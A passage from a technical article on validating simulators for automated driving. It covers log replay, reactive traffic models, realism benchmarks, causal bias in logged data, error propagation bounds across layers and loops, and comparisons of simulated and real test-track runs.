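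The study covers a single manoeuvre and reaches its explanation by ruling out alternatives. Wagner and colleagues propose adding a sensor model with a realistic delay but had not built one, so they could not show that it would restore the original behaviour. They also simulated 300 variations of the cut-in. The results clustered around the re-simulated risk, as expected, because the variations all lacked the delay too. Hundreds of variations of a wrong replay can therefore agree with each other and share the same error.

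### Letting recorded road users react

Even with a newly rendered view, the following car can still drive into the back of the simulated one. To prevent this, engineers have to replace recorded road users with reactive models. Nygaard and colleagues prefer to replace as few as possible, because recorded behaviour is closer to reality and a model may turn an aggressive driver into a polite one. Their method first runs the plain replay. If the simulated car collides or nearly collides with a road user, a second run replaces that road user with a model. If the second run produces a collision with another recorded road user, a third run replaces that one too, and so on. Human reviewers look only at cases where collisions persist.

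This removes many false failures but is less suited to finding false clearances, since a plain replay without a collision counts as a pass. As a partial safeguard, engineers using the patent's method can add a reactive road user where, for example, the simulated car brakes hard or swerves, to see whether the manoeuvre would have endangered someone. According to the patent, the simulated car may also perceive modelled road users perfectly, which hides perception faults.

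In *MIXSIM*, Suo, Wong and colleagues (2023) try to keep each recorded driver's intention while letting the details change. Their program, MixSim, first matches each vehicle's recorded path to a map of connected lane segments and infers its most probable route, such as staying on the motorway or taking the exit. A neural network then sets the vehicle's acceleration and steering at each step, based on the route, the map and the surrounding traffic. The network learned by imitating recorded drivers in closed-loop simulation, where its own errors affected what happened next.

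Suo and colleagues tested the reactions by changing the self-driving car's behaviour in motorway scenarios and measuring the percentage of vehicles that collided. They designed the changes so that the other drivers could reasonably avoid a crash. The rule-based drivers in the table follow their recorded paths but adjust their speed.

| Behaviour of the self-driving car | Plain replay | Rule-based drivers | MixSim |
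|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original scenario | 0.00 | 2.03 | 1.17 |
| Brakes, then follows its lane | 2.92 | 2.14 | 1.28 |
| Drives aggressively | 2.01 | 2.23 | 1.42 |

MixSim had the fewest collisions when the car behaved differently than in the recording, but 1.17% of vehicles collided even when the car repeated its recorded behavior exactly. Most of MixSim's collisions in the braking test are therefore probably model errors rather than effects of the braking. A developer using such a model needs this baseline collision rate to interpret the results.

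The motorway scenarios were simulated, so the test shows that MixSim's drivers can avoid crashes, but not that they react as people would. For recorded city traffic, Suo and colleagues compared the vehicles' simulated and real positions after six seconds and found an average error of 4.9 metres along the path and 0.7 metres across it. The inferred route determines where a driver goes but not how fast. Errors in speed matter in the braking example, where the outcome depends on a gap of 14 metres. However, a difference from the log is not always a fault, since a real driver might have chosen either speed.

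### Scoring the realism of simulated road users

Because several futures can be realistic, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores a model on a whole set of them. Montali and colleagues give each entrant 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic, and the model has to continue the scene for eight seconds, 32 times over. For each road user, they make a histogram of, say, the speeds in the 32 simulated futures, then look up how probable it makes the speeds in the log. With *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>) as the probability of the recorded value at step *t*, the score for one measure is

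*m* = exp( (1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>) ),

the geometric mean of the probabilities over *T* steps. They did this for nine measures of motion, interaction with other road users and position on the map. The overall score was a weighted average, with double weight for collisions and for leaving the road.

Even an exact copy of the log scores below 1, because the histogram pools all the time steps. If a car drove at 10 m/s for half the time and 12 m/s for the other half, the histogram from 32 exact copies would give each speed a probability of ½, for a score of 0.5. In 2023, copying the log scored 0.722 overall, and the best model scored 0.645.

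*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that the organisers revise the metrics and their weights every year, so scores from different years aren't comparable. A trivial model in which every road user keeps its last speed and heading scored 0.287 on the 2023 metrics and 0.399 on the 2025 metrics. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 on the 2024 metrics for SUMO, a rule-based traffic simulator. That is higher than the best 2023 score, but it doesn't show that SUMO is the better model.

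Waymo's *Sim Agents* leaderboard still uses the 2025 metrics, which added traffic-light violations. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal competition in 2026, but researchers can still submit models. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists leading results from the 2025 leaderboard. SMART-R1 is first with 0.7855, negligibly ahead of TrajTok with 0.7852. SMART-R1 scores 0.919 for position on the map, 0.811 for interaction and only 0.494 for motion. The motion score is low partly because of the scoring method, since even a copy of the log scored just 0.33 on acceleration in 2023. The paper also gives a score of 0.833 for copying the log, but that figure comes from a 2024 paper, so it may not be a ceiling for the 2025 scores.

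A higher realism score does not always mean safer driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, had a worse collision rate than models that had learned by driving among copies of themselves. Some of this difference is legitimate, because real drivers crash and a realistic model should too. But *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) found that measurement noise can make a recorded car appear to hit the edge of the road. The paper estimates that this happens in about 6% of scenarios. In one of them, a model that stayed on the road scored much lower than one that did not.

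For log replay, the most serious limitation is that entrants also control the simulated self-driving car. The score compares the simulated scene with what happened around the car when the log was recorded, so it measures how well a model continues the log. It doesn't test how the simulated drivers react to new driving software, which is the reason to use reactive models. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that testing entries with separate driving policies would be valuable.

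### Logs contain the old system's choices

A model fitted to driving logs may reproduce them perfectly and still be wrong about new software. Suppose half of all merging drivers are pushy and never give way, while the other half are timid and always do. The old software can often tell them apart from camera images, so it brakes for 90% of the pushy drivers and holds its speed for the other 10% and for all the timid ones. In 100 merges, it therefore holds its speed 55 times, and the other driver gives way in 50 of those.

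A traffic model trained only on positions and speeds from the old software's logs will learn that 91% of merging drivers give way to a car that holds its speed. If the new software always holds its speed, only 50% will give way, and the simulator will miss many conflicts. More logs from the old software wouldn't correct this error, and validation on held-back logs wouldn't reveal it, because the figure in those would also be about 91%. The validation data have to come from a system that makes different choices from the old software.

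*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) uses recorded data from video streaming. A streaming algorithm downloads a video in short chunks and chooses the quality of each. To test a new algorithm, engineers commonly replay the download speeds from old sessions. This assumes that the algorithm does not affect the speed, but it does. A connection takes time to reach full speed, so an algorithm that requests small chunks gets lower speeds on the same network.

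The usual replay calculates the seconds of video in reserve, *b*, as

*b*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = max(0, *b*<sub>*t*</sub> − *s*<sub>*t*</sub>/*c*<sub>*t*</sub>) + *T*,

where *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the size of the chunk, *c*<sub>*t*</sub> the recorded download speed and *T* the playing time of the chunk. Suppose the old algorithm requested small chunks and recorded 1 megabyte per second, and the new one requests 4 megabytes with three seconds of video in reserve. In the replay, the download takes four seconds and the video stalls. If the larger chunk would really have arrived at 2 megabytes per second, it would have taken two seconds, with no stall.

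The CausalSim simulator instead treats the recorded speed as the result of both the algorithm's choice and hidden network conditions. It estimates those conditions, then predicts the speed the new algorithm would have achieved under them. To separate the two causes, it uses data from Puffer, a streaming service that assigns an algorithm to each session at random. Because assignment is random, the hidden conditions should have the same distribution for every algorithm, and CausalSim learns a model that satisfies this requirement.

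Alomar and colleagues first tested CausalSim on more than 230,000 Puffer sessions with five algorithms. They left out one algorithm at a time and predicted the share of viewing time its users would spend waiting for stalled video. CausalSim's errors ranged from 2% to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for ordinary replay. A neural network trained on the same logs without the correction was off by 29% to 187%. Both alternatives were accurate only when the logs came from an algorithm similar to the one they were predicting.

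In a search for better settings for an algorithm called BOLA1, CausalSim evaluated more than 150 variants in two days. One variant then ran live on Puffer alongside BBA, an established competitor. Ordinary replay had predicted that the variant would stall 34% more than BBA, while CausalSim had predicted that BBA would stall 58% more than the variant. In the live experiment, BBA stalled 43% more, so a team that relied on ordinary replay would have rejected the better algorithm.

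The researchers could deploy only one variant, and the viewers and networks had changed since the original data was collected, so the comparison between the two algorithms is more meaningful than the exact percentages. CausalSim also ranked two algorithms with similar performance in the wrong order. Its main requirement, random assignment, is harder to meet on the road. A streaming service can assign algorithms at random because a bad choice only makes viewers wait a few seconds. In the merging example, the equivalent would be for the car to hold its speed against randomly chosen drivers, including pushy ones.

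## How errors pass from layer to layer and grow over time

CausalSim corrects one layer, the network, for the old software's choices. But even if engineers validate every layer on its own recordings, the assembled simulator may still be invalid.

### Why valid layers can make an invalid simulator

One cause is input shift, where a layer receives different inputs in the simulator from those on which engineers validated it. Suppose a braking model matches recorded stops by human drivers, who press the pedal progressively. In the simulator, a controller operates the brakes instead, and it jumps from zero to full braking in a single step. The recordings contain no such command, so the earlier match is little evidence that the model will respond correctly, even if the controller is an exact copy of the one in the production car.

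Two layers may also define the same value differently. A vehicle-dynamics layer often gives the car's position as the position of its rear axle. If the sensor layer treats that point as the centre of the car, it places every camera about 1.4 metres too far back, and obstacles ahead look farther away than they are. Both layers pass their own tests because the fault is in the connection between them.

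Developers of military simulations met this problem early because they wanted to build new exercises from existing parts, an ability they call composability. Weisel (2004), in *Models, Composability, and Validity*, distinguishes two kinds. Components are syntactically composable if engineers can connect them, and semantically composable if the combined model is meaningful. The components in the rear-axle example are syntactically but not semantically composable.

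In 2003, the US Defense Modeling and Simulation Office held a workshop where about 35 experts considered attaching labels to components. Morse (2004), in *Data and Metadata Requirements for Composable Mission Space Environments*, lists some of the properties these labels would record, including time resolution and whether a battalion appears as one unit or several companies. In her example of how a buyer might use the labels, a component scores 55.5 out of 100 on a weighted list of requirements. Morse acknowledges that this works only for a single component, not a set. Two components with perfect scores could still measure a car's position from different points.

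The National Research Council's *Defense Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis* (2006) warns that developers may promise composability but deliver parts that fit together only within a narrow domain. Managers may then think the problem is solved and see no reason to invest in solving it.

Errors also grow through feedback. In a closed loop, a small error at one step changes the conditions for every later step. Validating a layer one step at a time doesn't test how it performs under conditions altered by its own earlier errors.

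Mikel Petty and Eric Weisel gave the problem a formal statement, which Szabo (2010), in *Composable Simulation Models and Their Formal Validation*, summarises. They treat a model as a function *f* that takes the current state and an input and returns a new state and an output. A simulator with three layers is a composition of three functions, and a run executes it repeatedly, feeding the state back each time. If *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the simulator's state at step *t*, and *s*\*<sub>*t*</sub> the state of a perfect model given the same inputs, the composition is valid if

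*d*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*\*<sub>*t*</sub>) < *τ*<sub>*t*</sub> at every step,

where *d* is a distance and *τ*<sub>*t*</sub> the tolerance.

A layered simulator is valid only if its whole run stays within the error tolerance, and it can fail this test even when each layer meets the same tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is just over 0.1 and the first layer's output is off by 0.1, which is acceptable. The second layer exactly reproduces a real component that doubles its input, so it has no error of its own. But it also doubles the first layer's error to 0.2, which makes the combined simulator invalid.

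Szabo objects that the theory doesn't represent time and runs the functions in a strict order, so it can't describe a simulator in which one layer feeds several others at once. Her own version represents each component as a function of states over time, but it also compares the composition with a reference model. Nobody has a perfect model of a road or a call centre. Engineers have recordings, which show what a perfect model would have produced, but only in the situations they captured.

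A few kinds of models come with a theory of how they combine. Waites (2021), in the mailing-list post *Credibility “for EACH USE”*, gives the example of particles in a synchrotron, where one model describes their motion near the magnets and another describes it far from them. If the total rate of change is the sum of the two models' contributions, a program can apply them alternately over short time steps, and the error from splitting them shrinks as the steps get shorter. Waites stresses that this works only if the models' form meets strong conditions. For a mixed collection of models, he suspects we can say little more than that the interfaces match.

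### A bound on the error in a chain

Engineers can still calculate how bad the combined error could be. Take one layer, and let *S* be the real component and *M* its model. The real component receives the input *x*, while the model receives a slightly wrong input *x̂* from the layer before it. The difference between their outputs is at most

|*S*(*x*) − *M*(*x̂*)| ≤ |*S*(*x*) − *M*(*x*)| + |*M*(*x*) − *M*(*x̂*)|.

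The first term on the right is the error of the model on the real input, which is what a single-layer test with recorded inputs measures. Call its upper limit *ε*<sub>*c*</sub> for layer *c*. The second term is the change in the model's output due to the wrong input. If a change of one unit in the input changes the output by at most *L*<sub>*c*</sub> units, this term is at most *L*<sub>*c*</sub> times the incoming error. With *e*<sub>*c*</sub> as the total error after layer *c*,

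*e*<sub>*c*</sub> ≤ *L*<sub>*c*</sub> · *e*<sub>*c*−1</sub> + *ε*<sub>*c*</sub>.

Engineers need recordings to estimate *ε*<sub>*c*</sub>, but they can estimate *L*<sub>*c*</sub> by running the model alone with slightly altered inputs. This estimate tends to be too low because a limited number of trials may miss the inputs the model is most sensitive to. *L*<sub>*c*</sub> also converts units when, for example, one layer outputs a distance and the next a speed.

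Suppose three layers each add an error of 0.1, the first receives a perfect input, and the second and third multiply incoming errors by up to 2 and 1.5:

| Layer | Multiplier | Inherited error | Added error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Third | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

Each layer would meet an error limit of 0.1, but the whole chain could be off by 0.55. The first layer's error passes through both multipliers and contributes 0.3 to that total, while the second layer's contributes 0.15 and the third's contributes 0.1. Halving the first layer's error would therefore reduce the total by three times as much as halving the third's.

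The bound fails for layers that make sharp decisions. If a simulated driver brakes whenever the gap is below 20 metres, an error of one centimetre can determine whether the driver brakes, so no finite multiplier can bound the resulting error. The same is true of a simulated customer who either accepts an offer or hangs up.

### Fifty steps around a loop

In a closed loop, the same formula applies to each trip around the loop. If every trip multiplies the existing error by up to *L* and adds up to *ε*, the error after *T* steps is at most

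*e*<sub>*T*</sub> ≤ *ε* · (1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*<sup>*T*−1</sup>).

With *ε* = 0.01, a small difference in *L* decides whether the simulator is usable:

| *L* | Bound after 50 steps | Bound after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

When *L* is below 1, old errors fade as fast as new ones arrive, and the total never exceeds *ε* / (1 − *L*). A car's sideways position in its lane behaves this way because the driving software keeps steering back towards the middle. When *L* is exactly 1, errors add up, as they do when a simulated car is always slightly too slow and nothing corrects its position along the road. Values above 1 occur when a small difference can change the outcome. If two drivers reach a narrow gap at almost the same time, a lead of half a metre can decide who goes first, and if the simulator gets the order wrong, the simulated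 and real scenes will differ widely within a few seconds.

The multiplier *L* depends on the whole loop, including the system under test. New driving software that corrects its position less strongly can raise *L* from 0.9 to 1.1 without any change to the simulator. So a simulator that tracked reality for 50 steps with the old software may not track it for as long with the new software.

The formula also assumes that *ε* stays constant throughout the run. Engineers measured *ε* on recorded situations, but as the error grows, the simulated scene becomes less like them. The layers' error on these unfamiliar inputs is unknown, so the total error can grow faster than the table shows.

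### When the outputs are random

For layers that are random or make sharp decisions, bounding probabilities is more useful. The total variation between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose that, for every possible input, a layer's output distribution is within total variation *δ* of the real component's.

One can then imagine a real run and a simulated run that start from the same state. Until the runs differ, the next layer receives the same input in both, and its outcomes can be paired so that they differ with a probability of at most *δ*. After *n* such draws, the chance that the runs have differed at any point is at most *nδ*. The probability of a crash, or of any other event, can therefore differ between simulator and reality by at most *nδ*.

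With three layers at 2%, the bound grows by 6 percentage points per step. After 17 steps, or 1.7 seconds of driving at ten steps a second, it reaches 102%, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 100 points. Multiplying the chances that nothing has differed gives a slightly tighter bound of 1 − 0.98<sup>51</sup>, or 64%, which is still useless for estimating a crash rate. Keeping the error within one percentage point over 50 steps would require each layer to be within about 0.007% of reality.

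Nobody can check a requirement like that with recordings. Reeb, Patel and colleagues (2022) note in *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* that samples don't allow a reliable estimate of total variation. Total variation is also very strict. A simulated customer who says "send it back" where a real one would say "return it" counts as different, even if the agent responds identically. Engineers could treat such phrases as one event, but then they would need evidence that the wording doesn't affect the agent.

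The requirement "for every possible input" is just as hard to meet. A layer with an average deviation of 2% on its recordings might be perfect on 98% of them and completely wrong on the other 2%, perhaps the near-collisions. If new driving software gets into near-collisions five times as often, the average deviation becomes 10%. If every kind of situation is at most *k* times as common in use as in the recordings, the average deviation in use is at most *k* times the recorded average. If some situations never appear in the recordings, there is no such *k*, so the recorded average gives no bound.

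Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that its actions bring, has a related result called the simulation lemma. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a version of it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), where they used it to show that a program can learn to act nearly optimally from an approximate model of its surroundings. In a common modern form, each step earns a score between 0 and 1, and each later step counts for a fraction *γ* of the one before. If the simulator's next-state distribution is within total variation *δ* of the real one for every state and action, and its scores are correct, then for any policy (any rule for choosing actions) the expected totals *V* in reality and *V̂* in the simulator satisfy

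|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ *γδ* / (1 − *γ*)².

The square appears because a difference at one step can change the score at all later steps. A *γ* of 0.98 corresponds to a run of about 50 steps and a maximum total score of 50. With *δ* = 0.1%, the bound is 2.45, or about 5% of the maximum. With *δ* = 2%, it is 49, so almost any real score would be possible even if the simulator predicted a nearly perfect one.

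The lemma covers every policy, including software that nobody has driven yet. But its condition must hold for every state and every action, and a log contains only the actions that the old software took.

### Errors that cancel

These bounds describe the worst case, in which every error pushes in the same direction. Random errors partly offset each other. If each of 50 steps adds 0.01 in a random direction and *L* is 1, the typical total is 0.01 × √50, or about 0.07, far below the bound of 0.5. But a systematic error, such as a car model that always brakes slightly too hard, adds up to the full amount.

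Systematic errors in different layers can also cancel, which makes the final result more accurate but the faults harder to find. Suppose a sensor model makes a stationary truck look two metres farther away than it is, and the braking model stops the car in two metres less than the real brakes need. The driving software brakes two metres late, but the shorter stopping distance offsets the delay, so the final gap equals the one engineers recorded on the test track.

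Later, the supplier delivers a corrected braking model. The simulated car now stops two metres too close to the truck, and engineers may blame the new model even though it is correct. Calibrating a whole simulator against end results can produce these offsetting errors, because a wrong setting in one layer looks like an improvement when it cancels a fault in another. Engineers can detect them by also comparing the signals between layers with recorded data, here the distance that the sensor model reports.

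### Propagating the worst case from component data

Reeb and colleagues at Bosch developed a method that calculates an upper limit on a system's real failure rate from a simulator, separate recordings of each component and a sample of real inputs to the system. The method needs neither a known multiplier nor recordings of the complete system, which are often missing when the parts come from several suppliers.

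The method works in four steps:

1. Run the simulator and store every signal that passes between the layers.
2. Measure the discrepancy between the simulated inputs and the real ones.
3. For each layer in turn, look for the worst case. Give every recording of the real component a weight, so that the weighted inputs stay within the known discrepancy from the simulated inputs. Among all the weights that satisfy this, find those that put the weighted outputs as far as possible from the simulated outputs. That distance becomes the input discrepancy for the next layer.
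4. After the last layer, consider every distribution of final results within the last distance from the simulated results, and find the one with the most failures. Its failure rate is the bound.

Suppose engineers have recorded ten stops from the same speed, eight of 12 metres on dry roads and two of 20 metres on wet roads. The simulator uses wet roads in 20% of its runs, and its braking model gives 12 metres on dry roads but only 18 on wet ones. The engineers know that the real share of wet roads is within 10 percentage points of the simulated share. The worst case is 30% wet roads, so the two wet recordings together get a weight of 30%.

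Reeb and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy, but the Wasserstein distance is easier to calculate by hand. When the stops in the simulator and in the worst case are each sorted by length, 70% agree, 10% are 12 metres in the simulator and 20 in the worst case, and 20% are 18 metres in the simulator and 20 in the worst case. The distance is 0.1 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 metres. Of this, 0.4 metres would remain even with the right share of wet roads, because the braking model is wrong. The other 0.8 metres come from uncertainty about the inputs.

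The example also shows how such bounds become loose. Suppose a stop longer than 25 metres counts as a failure. The last step uses only the 1.2-metre distance and the simulated stops. Stretching an 18-metre stop to 25 adds 7 metres, so a distance of 1.2 metres allows up to 1.2 / 7, or 17%, of the stops to fail. Yet no recorded stop was longer than 20 metres, a fact lost when the comparison was reduced to a single number. Reeb and colleagues limit this looseness by assuming that the distribution of results has no sharp spikes and that results become rarer beyond the failure threshold. These assumptions are plausible for many systems, but a component that occasionally breaks down completely could produce a separate cluster of very bad results.

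Finding the worst weights in step 3 is hard because a search can stop at weights that are worse than all their neighbours but not the worst overall. The squared discrepancy depends on products of two weights, *α*<sub>*v*</sub>*α*<sub>*w*</sub>. Reeb and colleagues replace each product with an independent unknown, *A*<sub>*vw*</sub>, which makes the objective linear. The matrix *A* should equal *αα*<sup>T</sup>, but they require only that *A* − *αα*<sup>T</sup> be positive semidefinite, roughly the matrix equivalent of "not negative". The result is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve.

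The relaxed problem allows all the original solutions and some additional ones, so its maximum is at least as high as the original. Any error from the relaxation therefore makes the final bound more cautious. In most of the test cases, the relaxation made almost no difference. It does limit the amount of data, because 1,000 recordings of a component already produce about 500,000 unknowns, roughly the most that ordinary solvers can handle.

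### How the method performed

Reeb and colleagues tried the method on eight mathematical test problems from the engineering literature, with one to five components. They set each failure threshold so that the true failure rate was 1%. They used either a perfect or an inaccurate simulator, and either the right or the wrong distribution of inputs, with 40 runs for each combination.

They compared their method with two simpler ones. The first counts failures in the simulator and adds a standard 95% margin for the limited number of runs. The second trains a substitute model on the component recordings, measures how far its results are from the simulator's, and tightens the failure threshold by that amount. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method's supposed upper bound was below the true failure rate:

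| Simulator and inputs | Discrepancy propagation | Simulator runs only | Substitute model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 5.0 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| Inaccurate simulator | 0.0 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| Wrong inputs | 0.0 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| Both wrong | 0.0 | 67.5 | 75.0 |

The two simpler methods failed mostly when the inputs were wrong, because neither uses information about the real inputs. A statistical margin around simulated failures accounts for random sampling error but not for a fault in the simulator, even with more runs.

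Being right this often is not sufficient, since a method that always answered "at most 100%" would never be wrong. The bounds themselves, in per cent, were these for the problems with several components:

| Problem (components) | Both right | Inaccurate simulator | Wrong inputs | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chained solvers (2) | 14.9 | 15.2 | 26.4 | 26.7 |
| Branin (3) | 17.9 | 16.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
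| Four branch (4) | 36.4 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| Controlled solvers (4) | 10.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| Borehole (5) | 8.9 | 7.5 | 21.0 | 15.9 |

The true failure rate is 1% in every cell. Even with a perfect simulator and the right inputs, the method's upper bounds on that rate ranged from 9% to 36%. Dividing a problem into components often raised the bound. For the borehole problem, it rose from 1.1% with one component to 8.9% with five, although for the Branin problem it fell slightly, from 20.0% to 17.9%. The inaccuracies in the simulators hardly changed the bounds, while wrong inputs raised the Branin bound to almost 90%. For that problem, a team would gain far more from learning how customers use the product than from improving its models.

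Reeb and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are larger than safety approval would typically allow. A bound of 15%, for example, won't get a braking system approved. They suggest using the method as a check before expensive real tests, or after a supplier changes a single component of a product already in use. A bound of 90% would be a reason to look for the weak layer before booking a test track.

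The guarantee also requires that the recordings of each component cover all the inputs that occur in use, that engineers know how its output varies for a given input, and that the range of final results they consider includes every real one. With limited data, the method only estimates the bound, which is how its result could fall below the true rate in two of the 40 runs with a perfect simulator and the right inputs, though both results were close to 1%.

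For driving simulators and simulated conversations, a bigger obstacle is that the method handles each component once, in a fixed order, with signals that don't change over time. It can't handle a loop in which the car's movement alters the next camera image. Reeb and colleagues suggest summarising whole time series as single signals and leave feedback to future research. They mention earlier work by Friedman and colleagues (2021) that bounds the error in systems with loops, but that approach requires known multipliers like the *L* above and a fixed limit on each component's error. Engineers have neither for a simulated driver or customer.

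### Putting the uncertainty inside the layer

A team that can't use a worst-case bound may estimate the likely error. Teams commonly do this by comparing the simulator's final results with recordings and fitting a statistical model to the differences. Oliver and colleagues object that such a model describes only the quantity that engineers observed, and usually gives no way to infer the error in the quantity they need to predict. Oliver and colleagues instead put an uncertain term into the layer where the error arises and let the rest of the simulator carry it forward.

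In the earlier braking example, the real car decelerates at 5 m/s². Suppose the recordings, all from 10 m/s, leave a 5% uncertainty in the deceleration. The braking part of the stopping distance, speed² / (2 × deceleration), is then 10 metres, give or take about half a metre. An engineer who attached this half metre to the final result would also use it at 30 m/s. But if the uncertainty is in the deceleration, the formula gives 90 metres at that speed, give or take about 4.5 metres, which is nine times the uncertainty at 10 m/s.

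This works because the braking formula is reliable at both speeds and has only one uncertain number. If hard braking from 30 m/s overheats the brakes, an uncertainty estimated at 10 m/s will be too small wherever the engineer puts it. Reeb and colleagues reject learned error models for their purpose because they add assumptions and can't account for changed inputs. For a simulated driver, an engineer would have to guess how an uncertainty measured in light traffic carries over to a crowded junction.

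### Why longer runs fail more often

Validation results sometimes seem to show errors growing, because long runs fail to match the recordings more often than short ones do. Suppose engineers check an orbit simulator against recorded satellite paths. Its error exceeds the tolerance for 5% of manoeuvres with a single engine burn and for a third of those with several burns.

Part of that gap arises because each extra burn is another chance to fail. If each burn fails independently 5% of the time, a manoeuvre with two burns fails 9.75% of the time and one with three burns 14.3%. A manoeuvre would need eight burns for its failure rate to reach a third. If most of the manoeuvres have two or three burns, something else must also contribute to the gap.

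An error in one simulated burn can carry over into the next. If the first burn leaves a satellite in a nearly circular orbit one centimetre per second too fast along its path, the error changes its orbital period, and after a day the satellite is about 2.6 kilometres from where it should be. The simulator then starts the second burn from the wrong place.

Several other explanations would produce the same figures:

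- Manoeuvres with several burns take longer, so any error in the orbit has more time to grow, even if the burns themselves are perfect.
- They may be larger, or more common on types of satellites that the simulator models badly.
- If engineers calibrated the simulator mainly on single burns, the others are outside its tested range.
- The recorded orbit may be less accurate, because tracking stations have little time to measure the path between two burns.
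- With only a few dozen such manoeuvres, part of the difference could be chance.

The satellite may also have done something that wasn't in the simulator's inputs, such as firing its engines. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for space operations that uses the gap between a learned model's forecast and the later observation as a sign of unusual behaviour. A validation test would count the same gap as simulator error, so engineers need an independent record of when the engines fired.

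To separate these explanations, engineers can first compare single and multiple burns of similar size and total duration on the same type of satellite. They can then restart the simulator from the recorded orbit just before each burn and check the result over a fixed period afterwards. If second and third burns now fail the check 5% of the time, like single ones, the extra failures came from errors carried over from earlier in the run. If they still fail more often, either the simulator models those burns poorly or the recorded orbit between burns is too inaccurate to restart from.

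## Testing the assembled simulator against real runs

Restarting a simulator from recorded states helps engineers locate its errors, but developers also need to know how far to trust a complete simulated run. They can find out directly with a paired test, which runs the same scenario once in simulation and once for real, with the same version of the system under test, and compares the two runs.

Simulated and real runs can match from moment to moment in speeds, distances and decisions. If engineers test several systems, the simulated and real runs can produce the same ranking. A single case can also pass in both or fail in both.

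A simulated run can closely match a real one but give a different test result, and the two can give the same result even when the system behaved differently. Suppose a car has to stop before a barrier. If it stops 10 centimetres short in simulation but just touches the barrier on the track, the two runs are almost identical, but only the simulated one passes. If it stops 12 metres short in simulation and 2 metres short on the track, both runs pass although the braking was quite different.

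A correct ranking can also hide wrong verdicts. Here two cars drive the same four scenarios:

| Scenario | Car A, simulated | Car A, real | Car B, simulated | Car B, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 2 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 4 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Suppose cars A and B each drive the same four scenarios. A passes three in simulation and three in reality, and B passes one in each. The simulator gets the ranking and both success rates right, but four of its eight verdicts can still be wrong, because a car may not pass the same scenarios in simulation as in reality. In that case, two of the simulator's four passes are for runs that fail in reality. Now suppose A passes 91 of 100 scenarios in reality and B passes 90. If the simulator wrongly fails A in two scenarios and makes no other mistakes, 99% of its verdicts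 are right, but it ranks B above A.

### The same course of events

Volvo Cars uses a simulator called CSPAS to test the decision, planning and control parts of its driving software. Fei, Andersson and Tingberg (2024), in *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*, compared the simulator with runs on a test track, partly because international rules for automated lane keeping call for such evidence. They drove three manoeuvres five times each: the car approached a stationary target at 70 km/h, a slower vehicle cut in ahead of it, or the vehicle ahead changed lanes on a bend and revealed a stationary one. They aligned the recordings at a common distance from the target because no two track runs start from exactly the same position.

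They used two measures. Pearson's correlation, *r*, is 1 if the simulated values lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the real ones. The relative error compares the values themselves. With *m*<sub>*i*</sub> as the track values and *g*<sub>*i*</sub> as the simulated ones, it is

√( Σ(*m*<sub>*i*</sub> − *g*<sub>*i*</sub>)² / Σ*m*<sub>*i*</sub>² ).

Most correlations were above 0.9. The relative errors for individual track runs were less uniform:

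| Signal | Stationary target | Cut-in | Cut-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to target | 5–17% | 13–17% | 8–44% |
| Speed | 4–5% | 2–3% | 4–9% |
| Forward acceleration | 15–19% | 21–23% | 21–37% |

Correlation is a less strict measure than relative error. If the simulated car were 20% too fast at every moment, the relative error would be 20% but *r* would still be 1. The speeds match better than the accelerations because speed accumulates acceleration over time, so errors from braking too hard and too softly partly cancel out.

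Fei and colleagues also compared the simulation with the average of the track runs. For the distance in the cut-out, the error against that average was 14%, which hides the run with an error of 44%. They say two of the cut-out runs went less than ideally on the track. It is reasonable to discount those runs if the tests were botched, but if the real car sometimes reacts that way, the simulator should reproduce that behavior.

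The comparison doesn't test the sensor models. CSPAS had ideal sensor models, which report every visible object up to a maximum range, and the team adjusted that range until the simulated car detected the target at about the same distance as the real one. They made this adjustment using the same runs they later used for the comparison, so the close match is evidence only about what the car does after it detects something.

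Fei and colleagues graded the errors in fixed bands, from "excellent" below 10% to "poor" above 30%. *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation*, by Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues at Daimler Truck, bases its limits on the variation between real runs. They count a simulated and a real run as equivalent only if every pass/fail criterion gives the same result and the largest gap between the paths, the average difference in speed and the average difference in heading all stay below their limits. To set these limits, they measured the same differences between repeated track runs and chose values that should, with 95% confidence, cover 95% of those differences.

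In one scenario, a truck at motorway speed approached a stationary car and its emergency brake activated. The simulated run matched all five track runs on every pass/fail criterion, and three of them on the distances as well. The team then added an error to the simulated distance sensor, which made the truck brake earlier. The gap between the simulated and real paths exceeded its limit in all five comparisons, but every pass/fail result still matched the track, so those results alone would not have revealed the sensor fault.

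When the truck turned right across a pedestrian's path, the simulated path, speed and heading were all within their limits compared with one of the three track runs. But the simulated assistance system braked by itself, while the real one did not. The trajectories matched because the test driver stepped in.

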